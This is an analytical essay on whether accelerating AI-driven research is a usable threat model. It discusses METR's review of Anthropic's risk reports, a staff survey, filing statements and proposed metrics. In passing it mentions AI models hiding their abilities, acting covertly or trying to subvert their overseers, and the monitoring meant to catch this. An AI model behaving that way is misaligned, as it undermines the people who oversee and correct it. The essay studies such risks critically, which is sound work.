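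The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest extended progress it made before AI contributed much, and also with the progress it would expect today without much help from AI. By the earlier estimates, progress was 15 points a year before October 2025 and has been 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much had been, hypothetically, 18 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.6.

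Comparing Anthropic's pace with what it would have been without AI sets an even stricter test. On METR's central estimates, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so the company would have to reach 2.4 times its old pace to double that baseline. But Anthropic requires only that automation explain a "substantial part" of the doubling. That condition makes sense with the historical baseline but not with this one, where AI accounts for the whole difference by definition. Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable under the historical comparison, but someone applying a stricter one could accept the same measurements and disagree.

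### METR's reviews and Anthropic's filings

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge danger from a measured speed-up. In its February risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, because they couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher there. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

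METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey couldn't support that conclusion. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

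Five of the 16 at first chose a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then gave the reassuring one. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but it had received only summaries of them.

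METR's most important criticism was of Anthropic's argument, and it would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had reasoned that if AI couldn't fully automate research, the risk was low. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that automated AI research would give early warning of automated research in other dangerous fields, such as biology. In both cases, METR's objection was that Anthropic hadn't shown how what it measured was connected to the harm it wanted to rule out.

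METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. A specific claim such as "this model can automate research in a dangerous field" helps because months of public use can count against it, which is not true of the general claim that "AI research may run away."

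Anthropic's next report covered its models up to mid-July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that automated research was one of the report's four threat models. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The organisations could agree about the risk while the threshold remained in doubt because the two depend on different things. A gauge upstream can show that a river is rising fast, but whether a town floods also depends on the height of its banks. Similarly,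 crossing Anthropic's threshold means that models able to do serious harm may arrive sooner, but doesn't indicate which harm to expect.

Anthropic then changed its position twice in about two weeks, in filings for its stock market listing. In the original filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet the threshold. In a passage that Zinner quotes, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, stated that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

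The statement about the model and the statement about the company's direction can both be true. The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations, which is reasonable because benchmark scores reflect research that is already finished, so a company that waits for a clear trend will always act late. Kinniment and colleagues have also found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

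But outsiders can't test the new determination, even though the threshold began as an answer to the complaint about untestable claims. Anthropic didn't name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date, and the forecasts are among the material that it kept METR from publishing. The company's motives don't show whether the determination is correct either, because it had a commercial reason to look advanced just before it sold shares and a legal reason to warn investors of risks.

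### Advice on what to defend

A threat model should help people choose between defences, which is what the general claim does worst. A government with money for one new programme might spend it on screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing hospitals' computer systems or guarding data centres. Knowing that AI research may accelerate doesn't help it judge which would prevent the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how much the details matter. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish honest marketing from a scam, so they would rather rely on spam filters and other defences close to the victim than on the model's refusal.

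The general claim does help decide which defences to start first. If AI progress will become ten times faster a year from now, a law that takes three years to pass will arrive after 21 years' worth of progress at the old pace, one from the first year and 20 from the next two. If work on the law had started a year earlier, it would arrive after 11. A filter that takes a month to build can wait. So people who expect an explosion have a reason to begin with the defences that take longest, provided that those defences will still work against much more capable AI. This ordering doesn't account for how many people each defence protects.

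Anthropic's own plans show how quickly planners have to move from the general warning to particular threats. At the threshold, according to Zinner, the company aims to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests for misalignment, and internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These measures target theft, sabotage, misalignment and misuse. Acceleration is the reason to have them ready, but Anthropic had to consider each danger separately to choose them.

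*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was considering changes to its policy that would preserve human control.

For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further towards what the critics want. It describes specific pathways by which a misaligned model could do harm and assesses the risk from each. It also divides the argument into separate claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, so a critic can reject one and see how much of the conclusion still holds. Runaway feedback could be a reason to doubt particular claims in such an argument. For example, a company might have good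 evidence that its current model can't hide its abilities but, if progress is fast, much less evidence about the model it will have in two months.

### The standard for a risk factor

The objection is stronger when it is about harm than when it is about acceleration. Researchers have formal models of the loop and can measure its speed, but they have no comparable account of how that speed leads to harm, so they cannot rank defences. The general claim therefore fails as a threat model. It seems fairer to judge it as a risk factor, which people can act on without knowing how it causes harm, as smokers did when they quit.

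But people must be able to measure a risk factor, and they need evidence of how much the harm grows as the factor increases. Hospital staffing meets both requirements. Linda Aiken and colleagues found in 2002 that each additional surgical patient per nurse was associated with about 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days, and California requires hospitals to maintain minimum nurse-to-patient ratios.

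For AI research, METR's work partly meets the first requirement. But runaway feedback has no equivalent of Aiken's 7%, because nobody has estimated how much a doubling in the pace of AI research raises the chance of a serious accident. Without that estimate, nobody can say how much it would be worth paying to prevent the doubling. Arguments that safeguards will lag imply that the chance goes up, but not by how much.

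Better records could begin to fill this gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March 2026, proposes that companies and outside organisations track how much AI contributes to research, and with what consequences. It suggests measuring how researchers spend their time, how research spending is split between people and machines, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge of them. The paper also addresses whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities and whether oversight is keeping up with the pace of the work. Both questions bear directly on whether acceleration leads to danger.

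If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company could already look for evidence on whether faster progress outruns safeguards. It could count the serious faults that its staff found only after a model was in use, and compare the yearly totals before and after the change. If there were three a year before, twice as much progress with equally good safeguards should produce about six. Nine would mean that 50% more faults were slipping through for the same amount of progress. The comparison would be rough, because more capable models fail in new ways and testers get better at finding faults, but a steady three a year would still be evidence against the claim.
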